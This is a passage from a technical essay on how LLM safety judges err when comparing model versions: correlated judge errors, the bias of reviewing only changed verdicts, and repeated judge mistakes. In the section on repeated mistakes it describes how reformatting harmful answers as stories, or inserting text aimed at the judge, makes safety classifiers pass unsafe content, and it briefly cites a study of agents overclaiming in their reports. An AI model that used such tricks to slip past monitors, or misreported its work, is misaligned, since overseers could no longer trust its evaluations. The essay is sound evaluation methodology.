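How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them misses 20 percent of unsafe responses. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, and they disagree on another 32 percent, which go to the reviewers. If they miss exactly the same responses, both miss 20 percent, they never disagree about an unsafe response, and the second judge adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

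0.04 + 0.16*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors on unsafe responses, and 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, the variance of an error that occurs 20 percent of the time.

Using different companies' models doesn't make *ρ* zero. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of exam questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on a question in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the second set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

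*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Without that correction, two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would seem similar, because they would be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers warned that this could undermine juries of several models.

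They also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. One Qwen judge rated 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent to the Qwen model's 41. The effect remained when they controlled for accuracy, so a judge that resembles the model under test may be too lenient towards it.

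Exam questions are only a rough guide to how judges behave. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The study treated the majority label from 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. On 319 pairs they all gave the same answer, and 29 of those answers were wrong, so a person who reviewed only disagreements would have missed them.

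Kohli expressed the loss as an effective number of votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above about 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the judgments counted as errors may be defensible readings.

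Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer judges (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on choosing the better of two responses. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. The majority vote was right on 68 percent of these comparisons, while single judges averaged 71 percent.

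Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead everyone to make mistakes. Difficulty seems to explain little of the overlap between judges. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how smaller models did on the same items, the correlation between leading models on RewardBench barely changed. In Kohli's main dataset, difficulty accounted for only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

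Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one reduces the correlation between their errors. On RewardBench, the average correlation for such pairs was 0.07. But the smaller models were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the six leading models in the study. These averages imply that two leading judges would both be wrong on about 5.5 percent of items and disagree on 11 percent. A leading judge and a smaller one would both be wrong on about 4.8 percent and disagree on 35 percent. Reviewers would have to read about three times as many items for a small reduction in shared errors.

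Judges can often disagree on safety questions too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that the extent of disagreement varied with the safety criterion. Averaging the judges' scores takes less work than reviewing their disagreements, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, for responses to jailbreak attacks, averages over several judges still did not correlate clearly with human ratings.

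The next table shows what happens to 1,000 unsafe responses with the two judges from earlier that each miss 20 percent. The correlation of 0.60 comes from the three leading judges on safety data. The average correlation on the same data was 0.25 across a panel of eleven leading and smaller judges. Both figures are for errors in choosing the better response, so they only suggest how often judges would miss the same unsafe response.

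| Correlation *ρ* | Both judges miss it | Judges disagree | Both judges catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 320 | 640 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 240 | 680 |
| 0.60 | 136 | 128 | 736 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 800 |

The second judge is useful even at a correlation of 0.60. One judge alone would miss 200 unsafe responses, and reviewing the disagreements reduces that to 136 if the reviewers label them correctly. The reviewers also have to read safe responses that only one judge flagged. Suppose a test has 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, and each judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones, again with a correlation of 0.60. The reviewers then read about 376 safe responses and 13 unsafe ones, but they don't read the 14 unsafe responses that both judges passed. Disagreement can also help a team decide which items to sample more heavily.

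A team cannot tell from the number of disagreements how many errors the judges share. In the table, the judges disagree on 128 unsafe responses and both miss another 136. Two much better judges that each missed a different 64 unsafe responses would also disagree on 128, but they would have no misses in common. To find out which kind of pair it has, a team needs people to read some of the responses that both judges called safe.

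## Why correcting only the changed items leaves the result biased

Suppose reviewers read every item whose verdict changed, replace the judge's labels with the true ones without making any mistakes, and recalculate the totals. The new totals can still be wrong because nobody has checked the unchanged items, which usually make up most of the test. Human review still makes the new totals look more trustworthy than the judge's.

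### An example with 2,000 prompts

In this invented example, a developer runs 2,000 prompts on an old and a new version of a model. Two letters describe each pair of responses, S for safe and U for unsafe, with the old version first, so SU means the old response was safe and the new one is unsafe. The rows sort the prompts by their true labels, which the developer does not know, and the columns sort them by the judge's verdicts.

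| True labels | Verdicts SS | Verdicts UU | Verdicts SU | Verdicts US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 1,770 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 1,800 |
| UU | 30 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| SU | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| US | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 1,840 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 2,000 |

The new version is worse because it gave unsafe responses to 60 prompts that the old version had answered safely and fixed only 40, so the number of unsafe responses rose from 140 to 160. But the developer sees only the bottom row. The judge found 80 + 40 = 120 unsafe responses in each version, so the score did not change.

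The reviewers now read the 80 changed items. Of the 40 that seemed to get worse, 30 really did, 5 had two safe responses, and 5 had two unsafe responses. The 40 apparent improvements divide in the same way, into 30 real fixes and 10 judge errors. The reviewers correct all 20 errors and count again. Each version has 80 unsafe responses from the unchanged items, which nobody checked, and 10 from the changed items that were unsafe both times. The real fixes add 30 to the old version's count, and the real regressions add 30 to the new version's. The total is 120 for each version, as before. The developer can truthfully report that people read every change and found as many fixes as regressions.

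The other 30 regressions and 10 fixes are among the 1,840 prompts with two safe verdicts. McNemar's test does not justify skipping these prompts, because agreeing pairs are uninformative only if their *true labels* agree, and the developer grouped the prompts by the judge's verdicts, not their true labels. The true labels show 60 regressions and 40 fixes, so McNemar's statistic would be (60 − 40)²/100 = 4, a value that two equally safe versions would reach or exceed about 4.6 percent of the time. The statistic is 0 with the judge's verdicts and remains 0 after a perfect review of the changed items.

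### What the review leaves out of the change

The error in this example follows a general rule. For each prompt, let *t*(old) be 1 if the old response is truly unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and define *t*(new) the same way. The true change in the number of unsafe responses is the sum of *t*(new) − *t*(old) over all prompts.

Now split that sum between changed and unchanged items. For the changed items, a perfect review supplies both true labels, so it gets that part of the sum exactly right. For the unchanged items, the developer keeps two identical verdicts, which contribute zero to the reported change. Their real contribution is +1 for each masked regression, −1 for each masked fix and 0 for everything else. Therefore:

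**true change = change found by correcting the changed items + masked regressions − masked fixes**

In the example, 20 = (30 − 30) + 30 − 10. The equation holds regardless of how accurate the judge is or whether its errors are random, and it also holds within any category of prompts, such as those about self-harm.

Persistent judge errors do not appear in it. If the judge wrongly passes both responses to a prompt, it undercounts each version by one, and the two errors cancel when the developer subtracts. But they remain in the level, the number of unsafe responses in each version:

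| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses after review of the changed items | 120 | 120 |
| Unsafe both times, judged safe both times | +30 | +30 |
| Safe both times, judged unsafe both times | −20 | −20 |
| Masked fixes, where the judge missed the old response | +10 | 0 |
| Masked regressions, where the judge missed the new response | 0 | +30 |
| True number of unsafe responses | 140 | 160 |

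The level matters whenever a developer publishes a rate or compares it with a limit. If the limit for release were 150 unsafe responses on this test, the new version would pass with a count of 120 when it should fail with 160.

### When the change comes out right

Delta-only review measures the change correctly exactly when masked regressions and masked fixes are equally numerous. The dependable way to ensure this is to have neither, which requires a judge whose verdict changes whenever the true label does. Such a judge can still make any number of persistent errors. The two numbers can also match by coincidence, but reviewers couldn't tell that from the changed items.

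A judge that hides the same share of regressions as of fixes still biases the result, unless the true change is zero. If the judge hides a share *m* of each, the reviewers find (1 − *m*) times the true change. With half of each hidden, they would find 30 regressions and 20 fixes in the example, so they would correctly report a rise but put it at 10 instead of 20.

An uneven judge can also reverse the apparent direction of the change. In the example, it hides half of the regressions and a quarter of the fixes, which happens to cancel out the measured change. If it still hid half of the regressions but only a tenth of the fixes, the reviewers would find 30 regressions and 36 fixes, and the new version would look safer than the old one.

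Correcting the changed items can even move a total away from its true value. Suppose the masked items stay the same, but the judge also produces 30 false flips towards unsafe and 10 towards safe. The results then show 60 apparent regressions and 40 apparent fixes, a net rise of 20 unsafe items, which is correct by luck. The reviewers correctly remove the false flips, which leaves 30 regressions and 30 fixes, so they report no change. Their work is still useful because it confirms 30 regressions that somebody can fix, but it doesn't measure how many regressions there are in total.

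### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have argued about a very similar procedure since the 1990s. The problem arises when a new test for an infection may be better than the older test it is compared with. If the new test is positive and the older one is negative, the new test may be wrong, or it may have detected an infection that the older one missed.

In discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, a laboratory runs an older test and a new one on every specimen and sends only the disagreements to a third test, the resolver. It corrects the older test's results wherever the resolver contradicts them, then recalculates the new test's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it detects, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears. For a safety judge that treats "unsafe" as the positive result, sensitivity is one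 minus the miss rate and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its expert panels about the practice in 1998 and eventually advised against it. The FDA's nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an example with 220 subjects. A reference standard, the best available method of diagnosis, shows who has the condition.

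| New test | Older test | Subjects | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 subjects and are both wrong about 7 of them. Six of those 7 have the condition but tested negative on both, and the other is healthy but tested positive on both. In all, 51 people have the condition and the new test detects 44, so its true sensitivity is 86.3 percent.

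In discrepant analysis, a researcher retests only the 9 subjects on whom the two tests disagree. The resolver is positive for all 5 subjects whom only the new test flagged, so they join the 40 on whom both tests were positive. Of the 4 whom only the older test flagged, 3 are healthy and join the negatives, and 1 is a case the new test missed. The revised table therefore shows that the new test detected 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8 percent. The 6 people whom both tests missed are never retested, so they count as healthy.

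Before the retest, the new test had been positive for 40 of the 44 people the older test flagged, or 90.9 percent. That figure was also too high, but much closer to the truth than the corrected one. The FDA calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison.

The FDA also points out that the revision can only make the tests look more alike, because retesting can move a subject from disagreement to agreement but never the other way. In the example, agreement rises from 95.9 to 99.5 percent. If fair coin flips replaced the resolver, an average of 4.5 of the 9 disagreements would be settled in the new test's favor, and agreement would still rise to about 98 percent.

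A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence because it depends on the mix of cases tested. When the FDA made the healthy group in its example four times as large and kept everything else the same, agreement rose from 95.9 to 97.5 percent, although neither test had improved. The share of the older test's positives that the new test also flagged fell from 90.9 to 76.8 percent. A developer could similarly raise the share of unchanged items in a safety test by adding harmless prompts that both versions answer safely.

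The FDA says that to get unbiased estimates, researchers must resolve disagreements with a reference standard and also apply it to at least some of the subjects on whom the tests agree. They can check a random sample of all subjects, or every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, and then apply a statistical correction for the partial checking.

### What retesting disagreements can show

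The FDA concedes that using a reference standard to retest the cases where two tests disagree shows which test is right more often. When the tests agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the agreements cannot favour either one. In the example, the new test was right in 8 of the 9 disagreements and the older test in 1, so the new test has 7 more correct results, however many errors both tests made on the other 211 subjects.

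The retest does not give the difference in sensitivity. The new test detected 5 people whom the older one missed and missed 1 whom the older one detected, a net gain of 4. To turn that into a percentage, the researcher must divide it by the number of people who have the condition. There are 51 of them, but the retest identifies only 6 because the other 45 were not retested.

The concession does not cover a comparison of two model versions. Two medical tests examine one specimen, which has one true state, whereas a judge examines two responses whose true labels can differ. A specimen that both tests get wrong resembles a persistent judge error, but discrepant analysis has no equivalent of a masked regression. In this respect delta-only review is less defensible than the medical practice, because the unchanged items can hide a difference between the versions as well as errors common to both.

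If two judges label the same responses and people correctly review every disagreement, the reviewers can tell which judge is right more often on that set, but not how often either one is right.

### The defenders and the critics

Researchers who stopped using discrepant analysis often had to treat the older test's results as correct. This introduces another bias, because every infection that only the new test detects counts as a false positive.

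Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, compared the two biases for chlamydia tests. The older test was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium, and the new one amplified the bacterium's genetic material. Green and colleagues examined a one-way form of discrepant analysis that retests only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture. They concluded that its bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from relying on culture. However, the accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100 percent or slightly lower.

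A hypothetical example shows why such a small difference matters. Suppose 100 of 2,000 people have the infection. Culture detects 70 of them and the new test detects 90. If their misses are independent, both tests detect 63, only the new test detects 27, only culture detects 7, and both miss 3. Suppose also that the new test never flags a healthy person and the resolver is always right.

| Estimate for the new test | Truth | If culture never flags a healthy person | If culture flags 1 percent of healthy people |
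|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, culture taken as the truth | 90% | 90.0% | 70.8% |
| Sensitivity, after one-way retesting | 90% | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| Specificity, culture taken as the truth | 100% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Specificity, after one-way retesting | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Retesting corrects the specificity in both columns, which supports the defenders. In the first column, the sensitivity estimate was correct before retesting and is slightly too high afterward. In the second, retesting improves a very bad sensitivity estimate but leaves it more than 12 points too low. Most of that error comes from the 19 healthy people whom culture flagged as infected. The new test correctly cleared them, but nobody retests them, so they count as infections that the new test missed.

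Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derived formulas for such errors. When the two tests err independently, treating an imperfect reference as the truth makes the new test's sensitivity look too low unless the reference gives no false positives. They were also surprised to find that discrepant analysis was preferable in some scenarios.

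The statistician Alula Hadgu was one of the most persistent critics of discrepant analysis. According to Subtil and colleagues, the critics argued that the method is inherently biased and overestimates accuracy in most situations. The critics also called it unscientific because the new test helps determine who counts as having the disease. Researchers recheck a specimen only if the new test disagrees with the old one, so the new test influences the standard used to evaluate it. Delta-only review is similarly circular, since the judge's verdicts determine which of its verdicts people check.

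Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, identified which errors are missed when only disagreements are retested. The older test can miss an infection or flag a healthy person, and the new test can agree or disagree with it in either case, which makes four kinds of error, all of which affect the estimates. Retesting every disagreement reveals the two kinds where the new test was right, but not the two where both tests were wrong. In the FDA's example, the retest finds 8 of the older test's errors and misses the other 7.

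They also showed that the revised sensitivity and specificity, although always higher than the original figures, are not always further from the truth. In their invented data, the new test's sensitivity is 90 percent when measured against the older test, and about 95.6 percent when a perfect resolver has checked a sample from all four cells. Resolving every disagreement and trusting every agreement would give about 98.6 percent, which is closer to the truth than the original figure. In the FDA's example, the revised figure is further from the truth.

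The defenders were therefore right that discrepant analysis can reduce bias, and that abandoning it does not make the older test accurate. But researchers need to know whether it has reduced the bias in their own study, and that depends on errors among the agreeing results. The critics have largely prevailed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review from 2019, notes that researchers typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. Checking agreements also need not require a very large number of tests. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 800 resolver tests spread over agreements and disagreements matched the precision of about 1,450 tests done without first sorting the results into those two groups.

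### Two studies from October 2026

The FDA's advice did not end the practice. Two evaluations of new test panels, published a day apart in October 2026, handled their disagreements in opposite ways. Both had authors who worked for the panel's maker or one of its subsidiaries.

In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested spinal fluid from patients with suspected brain infections. For most pathogens, they compared the new panel with an established one called BioFire. The new panel detected 222 of the 260 infections that the comparison tests had found, or 85.4 percent. The researchers then investigated the 62 disagreements, using other laboratory tests where enough fluid remained, and recalculated the figure, which rose to 95.3 percent. They published both figures and cited the higher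 one as support for the panel's reliability.

Nearly all of the increase, to 223 out of 234, came from a smaller denominator. After the retests, the researchers added one confirmed detection by the new panel and removed 27 of its 38 apparent misses, concluding that the pathogen had not been there. They left the 222 shared positives and more than 25,000 shared negatives unchanged, so any infection that both panels missed is still counted as a negative.

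The retests could also be wrong. In at least five of the 27 removed cases, another routine test had also been positive. In one, a possible fungal infection, a test for the fungus's antigen was positive and the follow-up genetic test was negative. Farnsworth and colleagues counted the sample as truly negative, although they describe antigen testing as more sensitive for that infection.

Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, compared another new panel with a BioFire panel for respiratory infections. The two panels disagreed 86 times, 68 times on 1,482 newly collected specimens and 18 times on archived ones. An independent laboratory that did not know the earlier results ran a third panel on these cases, which matched the new panel 55 times and BioFire 31 times. The researchers reported these numbers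 and changed none of the original results.

They explained that they had used the third panel only on disagreements, so they could not treat it as a reference standard. It also had its own blind spots, and the specimens had been stored longer by the time of the retest. They therefore declined to say which panel had been wrong in any given case.

This restraint made the new panel look worse. It detected the common cold viruses and their relatives in 172 of the 188 new specimens in which BioFire had found them, or 91.5 percent, the lowest figure for any pathogen with many cases. The third panel found a virus in only 3 of the 16 apparent misses, and it confirmed 2 of the 5 detections that only the new panel had made. The meningitis study's method would have raised the result to 174 of 177, or 98.3 percent, but Tai and colleagues kept 91.5 percent as their main estimate.

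*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) also reports its follow-up tests but doesn't use them to recalculate performance. The instructions for the FDA-cleared version do the same.

A developer can report a safety regression test in the same way. For the 2,000 prompts, it would publish the judge's table unchanged, with 40 apparent regressions and 40 apparent fixes, and state separately that reviewers confirmed 30 of each. It would also state that the 120 unsafe responses per version are the judge's count and that nobody reviewed the other 1,920 prompts. Readers would still not learn that the new version is worse, but they would not mistake a partly corrected total for a measurement of safety.

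## Persistent judge errors: when the same mistake is made about both versions

In the 2,000-prompt example, reviewers found all 20 judge errors that flipped a verdict, but none of the 50 that the judge made about both versions' responses.

Whether a judge's error is random or systematic depends largely on its cause. Random errors come from chance variation in the judge's output, so a second run may give a different verdict. Systematic errors come from something that misleads the judge whenever it is present, such as a writing style or a gap in the instructions.

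### Random errors flip verdicts

Suppose both versions respond unsafely to 1,000 prompts, and a judge misses 10 percent of unsafe responses. The earlier formula for two judges also works for one judge and two responses. If *m* is the miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's errors on the old and new responses, the judge misses both responses with probability *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*), and its verdict changes with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *ρ*).

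| Correlation *ρ* | Missed both times | Verdict changes | Caught both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (errors are random) | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 855 |
| 1 (errors always repeat) | 100 | 0 | 900 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but it sends reviewers 180 prompts when its errors are random and none when they always repeat. From those 180 prompts, reviewers learn that the responses are unsafe and that the judge misses some of them.

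Real judges have some randomness, even when developers try to remove it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a judge still varied between identical runs when its version was fixed and its temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output, was set to zero. The amount of randomness depends heavily on the task. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge compared the responses of two models chosen to be closely matched, and 21.2 percent of the results for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun, although the total moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The researchers warn that a judge that classifies responses as safe or unsafe would need its own measurement.

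Verdicts were much steadier on a clearer task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents that had skipped some of their assigned files admitted this in their reports, left it out or claimed otherwise. The model judged each of 774 runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1 percent of runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time.

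A judge's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy, though. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score student essays at least three times each, and found that averaging the repeated scores made them more stable but no closer to human accuracy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) separates two abilities: keeping a verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and changing it when a small edit does. The judges scored 0.945 on the first and 0.319 on the second.

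Developers often reduce a judge's random errors by lowering its temperature or taking the majority of several verdicts. This saves reviewers from reading false flips, but it removes the only judge errors that delta-only review finds and leaves the systematic errors in place.

### Why a mistake repeats

A judge that gives one response the same wrong verdict every time may still judge the next version's response correctly, because the text is different. The error persists only if its cause is present both times.

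Both versions always receive the same prompt. Judges usually read the request together with the response, and they seem to misjudge some requests whatever the model writes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges assessed responses to 100 harmful requests, and their accuracy varied widely from one request to another. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70 percent, from a baseline that the paper reports as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another. Some of that gain arises because the researchers chose the requests using the same results.

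The two versions may also share a way of writing. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four openly available safety judges on 100 responses, half of them unsafe according to a majority of three human annotators. They then had a language model rewrite every response as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. People who labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the judges' labels agreed with the original labels in 99 to 100 percent of cases, so the rewriting had hardly affected safety. It did affect how many unsafe responses the judges missed, in percent:

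| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

With 50 unsafe responses, each one counts for two percentage points, so differences of two or four points mean little. The HarmBench classifier's increase, from 6 missed responses to 18, is harder to dismiss. Llama Guard missed no more unsafe stories than before but flagged more safe ones, 18 percent instead of 12. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and a current judge may cope better with fiction. But if both versions of a model tend to answer a dangerous request with a story, a judge with this weakness will pass both. (If only the new version does so, the judge's error rate depends on the version, which is a separate problem.)

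Some responses contain text meant to influence the judge. Eiras and colleagues added such text to responses while leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, then judged every unsafe response safe. A prompt that reliably produces such text could cause the same error in release after release.

Ambiguous instructions cause repeated errors too. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A judge that looks for real help to a criminal would call some of the same responses safe. Both definitions are defensible, and if the rubric says only "harmful", the judge applies its own definition to both versions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested six judges on about 350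 safety prompts in six languages, using six criteria and no reference labels. The judges' disagreement was uneven, which suggests that some criteria leave more room for interpretation than others, but without labels the study can't show which judges were wrong.

### A fault in the grading code

The code that converts the judge's text into a label can be wrong even if the judge is right. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) describe such a fault in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They were studying whether small language models abandon correct answers to trivia questions when a user objects. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, replied with one of four words: CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR.

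Their first run produced 190 correct answers, 10 retracted and none incorrect. It also gave a model with only 1.5 billion parameters a perfect score for its answers before any user objected. A later screening of 300 questions put that model's accuracy at 46.6 percent. The researchers had read transcripts containing wrong answers, so they knew these results were impossible. Their code had first checked whether the judge's reply contained the string "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it recorded every incorrect answer as correct. They fixed this by matching whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first.

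A safety test can contain exactly the same fault, because "UNSAFE" contains "SAFE":

```python
def parse(reply):
    if "SAFE" in reply:        # also true of "UNSAFE"
        return "safe"
    if "UNSAFE" in reply:      # can never be true here
        return "unsafe"
```

Comparing two versions would not expose this. The code labels every response from both versions safe, so all the prompts fall in cell *a* of the table of old and new verdicts. The total does not change, and there are no changed items to review. The result would be the same even if the old version gave 5 unsafe responses and the new one gave 500.

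Aamir and Bin Adil caught the fault because they looked at the results of a single run and found them unbelievable. A safety team may find that harder, since it hopes to see no unsafe responses. Planting a few known unsafe responses would reveal this fault too, provided they also pass through the grading code.

Less extreme faults don't produce impossible numbers. Before using a judge, the same researchers graded each reply by searching it for the correct answer. This fails on a reply like "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", where the model mentions the correct answer, Mars, but abandons it. Switching to the judge changed 134 of 772 labels for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. The string search had understated how often the models gave in by about 18 and 24 percentage points, respectively. Because the researchers had saved the transcripts, they could correct the labels in minutes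 without rerunning the models.

### Two human checks of safety judges

People have to label responses to measure how often a judge is wrong, and the measured error rate depends on which responses they choose. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a large check on a restricted set of responses. The researchers attacked four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using direct requests and four automated jailbreak methods. They compared human labels with the verdicts of Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

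The paper gives two different totals for its labelled responses. The abstract gives 6,642, which matches the 2,370 responses the researchers labelled themselves plus the 4,272 they paid for. Another passage gives 6,442, apparently a slip. The paper also lists 1,437 responses as harmful ("78%") and 5,205 as harmless ("22%"). These counts add up to 6,642, but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is about 22 percent of the total. The distribution of scores also supports the counts. The labellers used a five-point scale on which 3 and above meant harmful, and according to the paper, higher scores were progressively rarer. If so, the three harmful levels can hold at most 60 percent of the responses, so 78 percent is impossible.

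For the main comparison, the researchers used 2,746 responses, split equally between harmful and harmless for every combination of attack and model. Random guessing would be right half the time on this set, and many of the judges did little better. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to direct requests ranged from 45 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 58 percent for the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful did not solve the problem.

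These figures come from a filtered sample, so they don't measure a judge's accuracy on an ordinary safety test. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses first, and people labelled only those it rated harmful. The sample therefore leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and keeps many harmless responses that StrongREJECT had misclassified. About 78 percent of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts were false alarms. The sample can't show how many unsafe responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the ones it passed. For the other four judges, it can show misses only among the responses StrongREJECT flagged.

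The researchers explained that labelling the rest would have used up their budget on responses that nearly everyone would agree were safe. This is the argument for delta-only review again, and it has the same cost. They also corrected the reported success rates of attacks by multiplying them by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. That removes false alarms but does not add back misses. If a judge flags a share *q* of all responses, a share *p* of those are unsafe, and a share *u* of the passed responses are unsafe too, then

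true unsafe rate = *qp* + (1 − *q*)*u*

The correction keeps only the first term, so with *q* at 10 percent and *p* at 22 percent, it gives 2.2 percent. If 1 percent of the passed responses are unsafe, the true rate is 3.1 percent.

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller check that included responses the judge had called safe. They were testing a defence for models that take spoken input, and their judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained to recognise refusals. People labelled 500 responses from five models, with and without the defence, without knowing which model had produced a response, whether the defence was on, or how the judge had labelled it.

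| Human label | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses, or 1.6 percent, and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, or 13.7 percent. If the 186 were a simple random sample, three misses would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 5 percent. But the researchers could estimate the rate, which the much larger study could not do for its screening judge.

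In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused and then added related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger, advice on prevention or a legal alternative. Lin and colleagues concluded that the judge was reacting to the topic, and called this a systematic bias rather than noise. A model family that habitually refuses this way will trigger the same false alarm in each version.

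The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different judges on different kinds of response, and one deliberately focused on suspicious cases. Neither provides an error rate that another team could apply to its own judge and prompts.

### What persistent errors do to a release

Persistent errors make the reported level of safety wrong, and a formula gives the size of the distortion. If *π* is the true unsafe rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the judge reports

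*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*

With the judge error rates from the *SARSteer* check, a model that responds unsafely to 2 percent of prompts gets a reported rate of 15.4 percent. If a new version halves the true rate to 1 percent, the reported rate falls only to 14.5 percent. The developer sees a small improvement on a poor score, even though the true rate was much lower than reported and fell by half. A judge with many misses and few false alarms makes the reported rate too low instead.

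Known bad behaviour can also survive from one release to the next. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, 20 get unsafe responses from both versions and 980 get safe ones, and that the judge always repeats its errors. It then flags about 154 prompts as unsafe for both versions, of which 134 are false alarms. A reviewer who checks ten of these at random can expect to find one or two real problems, and may well decide that the list is mostly noise. Under delta-only review, nobody has a reason to return to the list because none of its entries is new, so the 20 unsafe behaviours go out with the next version even though the judge recorded them.

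A fix can even look like a regression. Suppose the old version answered a dangerous request with a story containing usable instructions, and the judge missed it. The new version refuses and explains the danger, but the judge flags the refusal as unsafe. The verdict changes from safe to unsafe while the true label changes from unsafe to safe. A reviewer who reads both responses will recognise the improvement, but an automatic gate will count a new failure. If a team repaired a parser that had labelled everything safe and then compared the new results with stored verdicts, it would see false regressions on a larger scale.

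### When the judge itself changes

Developers replace judges for ordinary reasons: a better model comes out, or a provider withdraws the old one. To separate the effect of the new judge from that of the new model, they need to run the new judge on the old responses too. In this invented example, they also run the old judge on the new responses, and the cells show the share of responses that each judge calls unsafe:

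| | Old version's responses | New version's responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old judge** | 4% | 3% |
| **New judge** | 7% | 6% |

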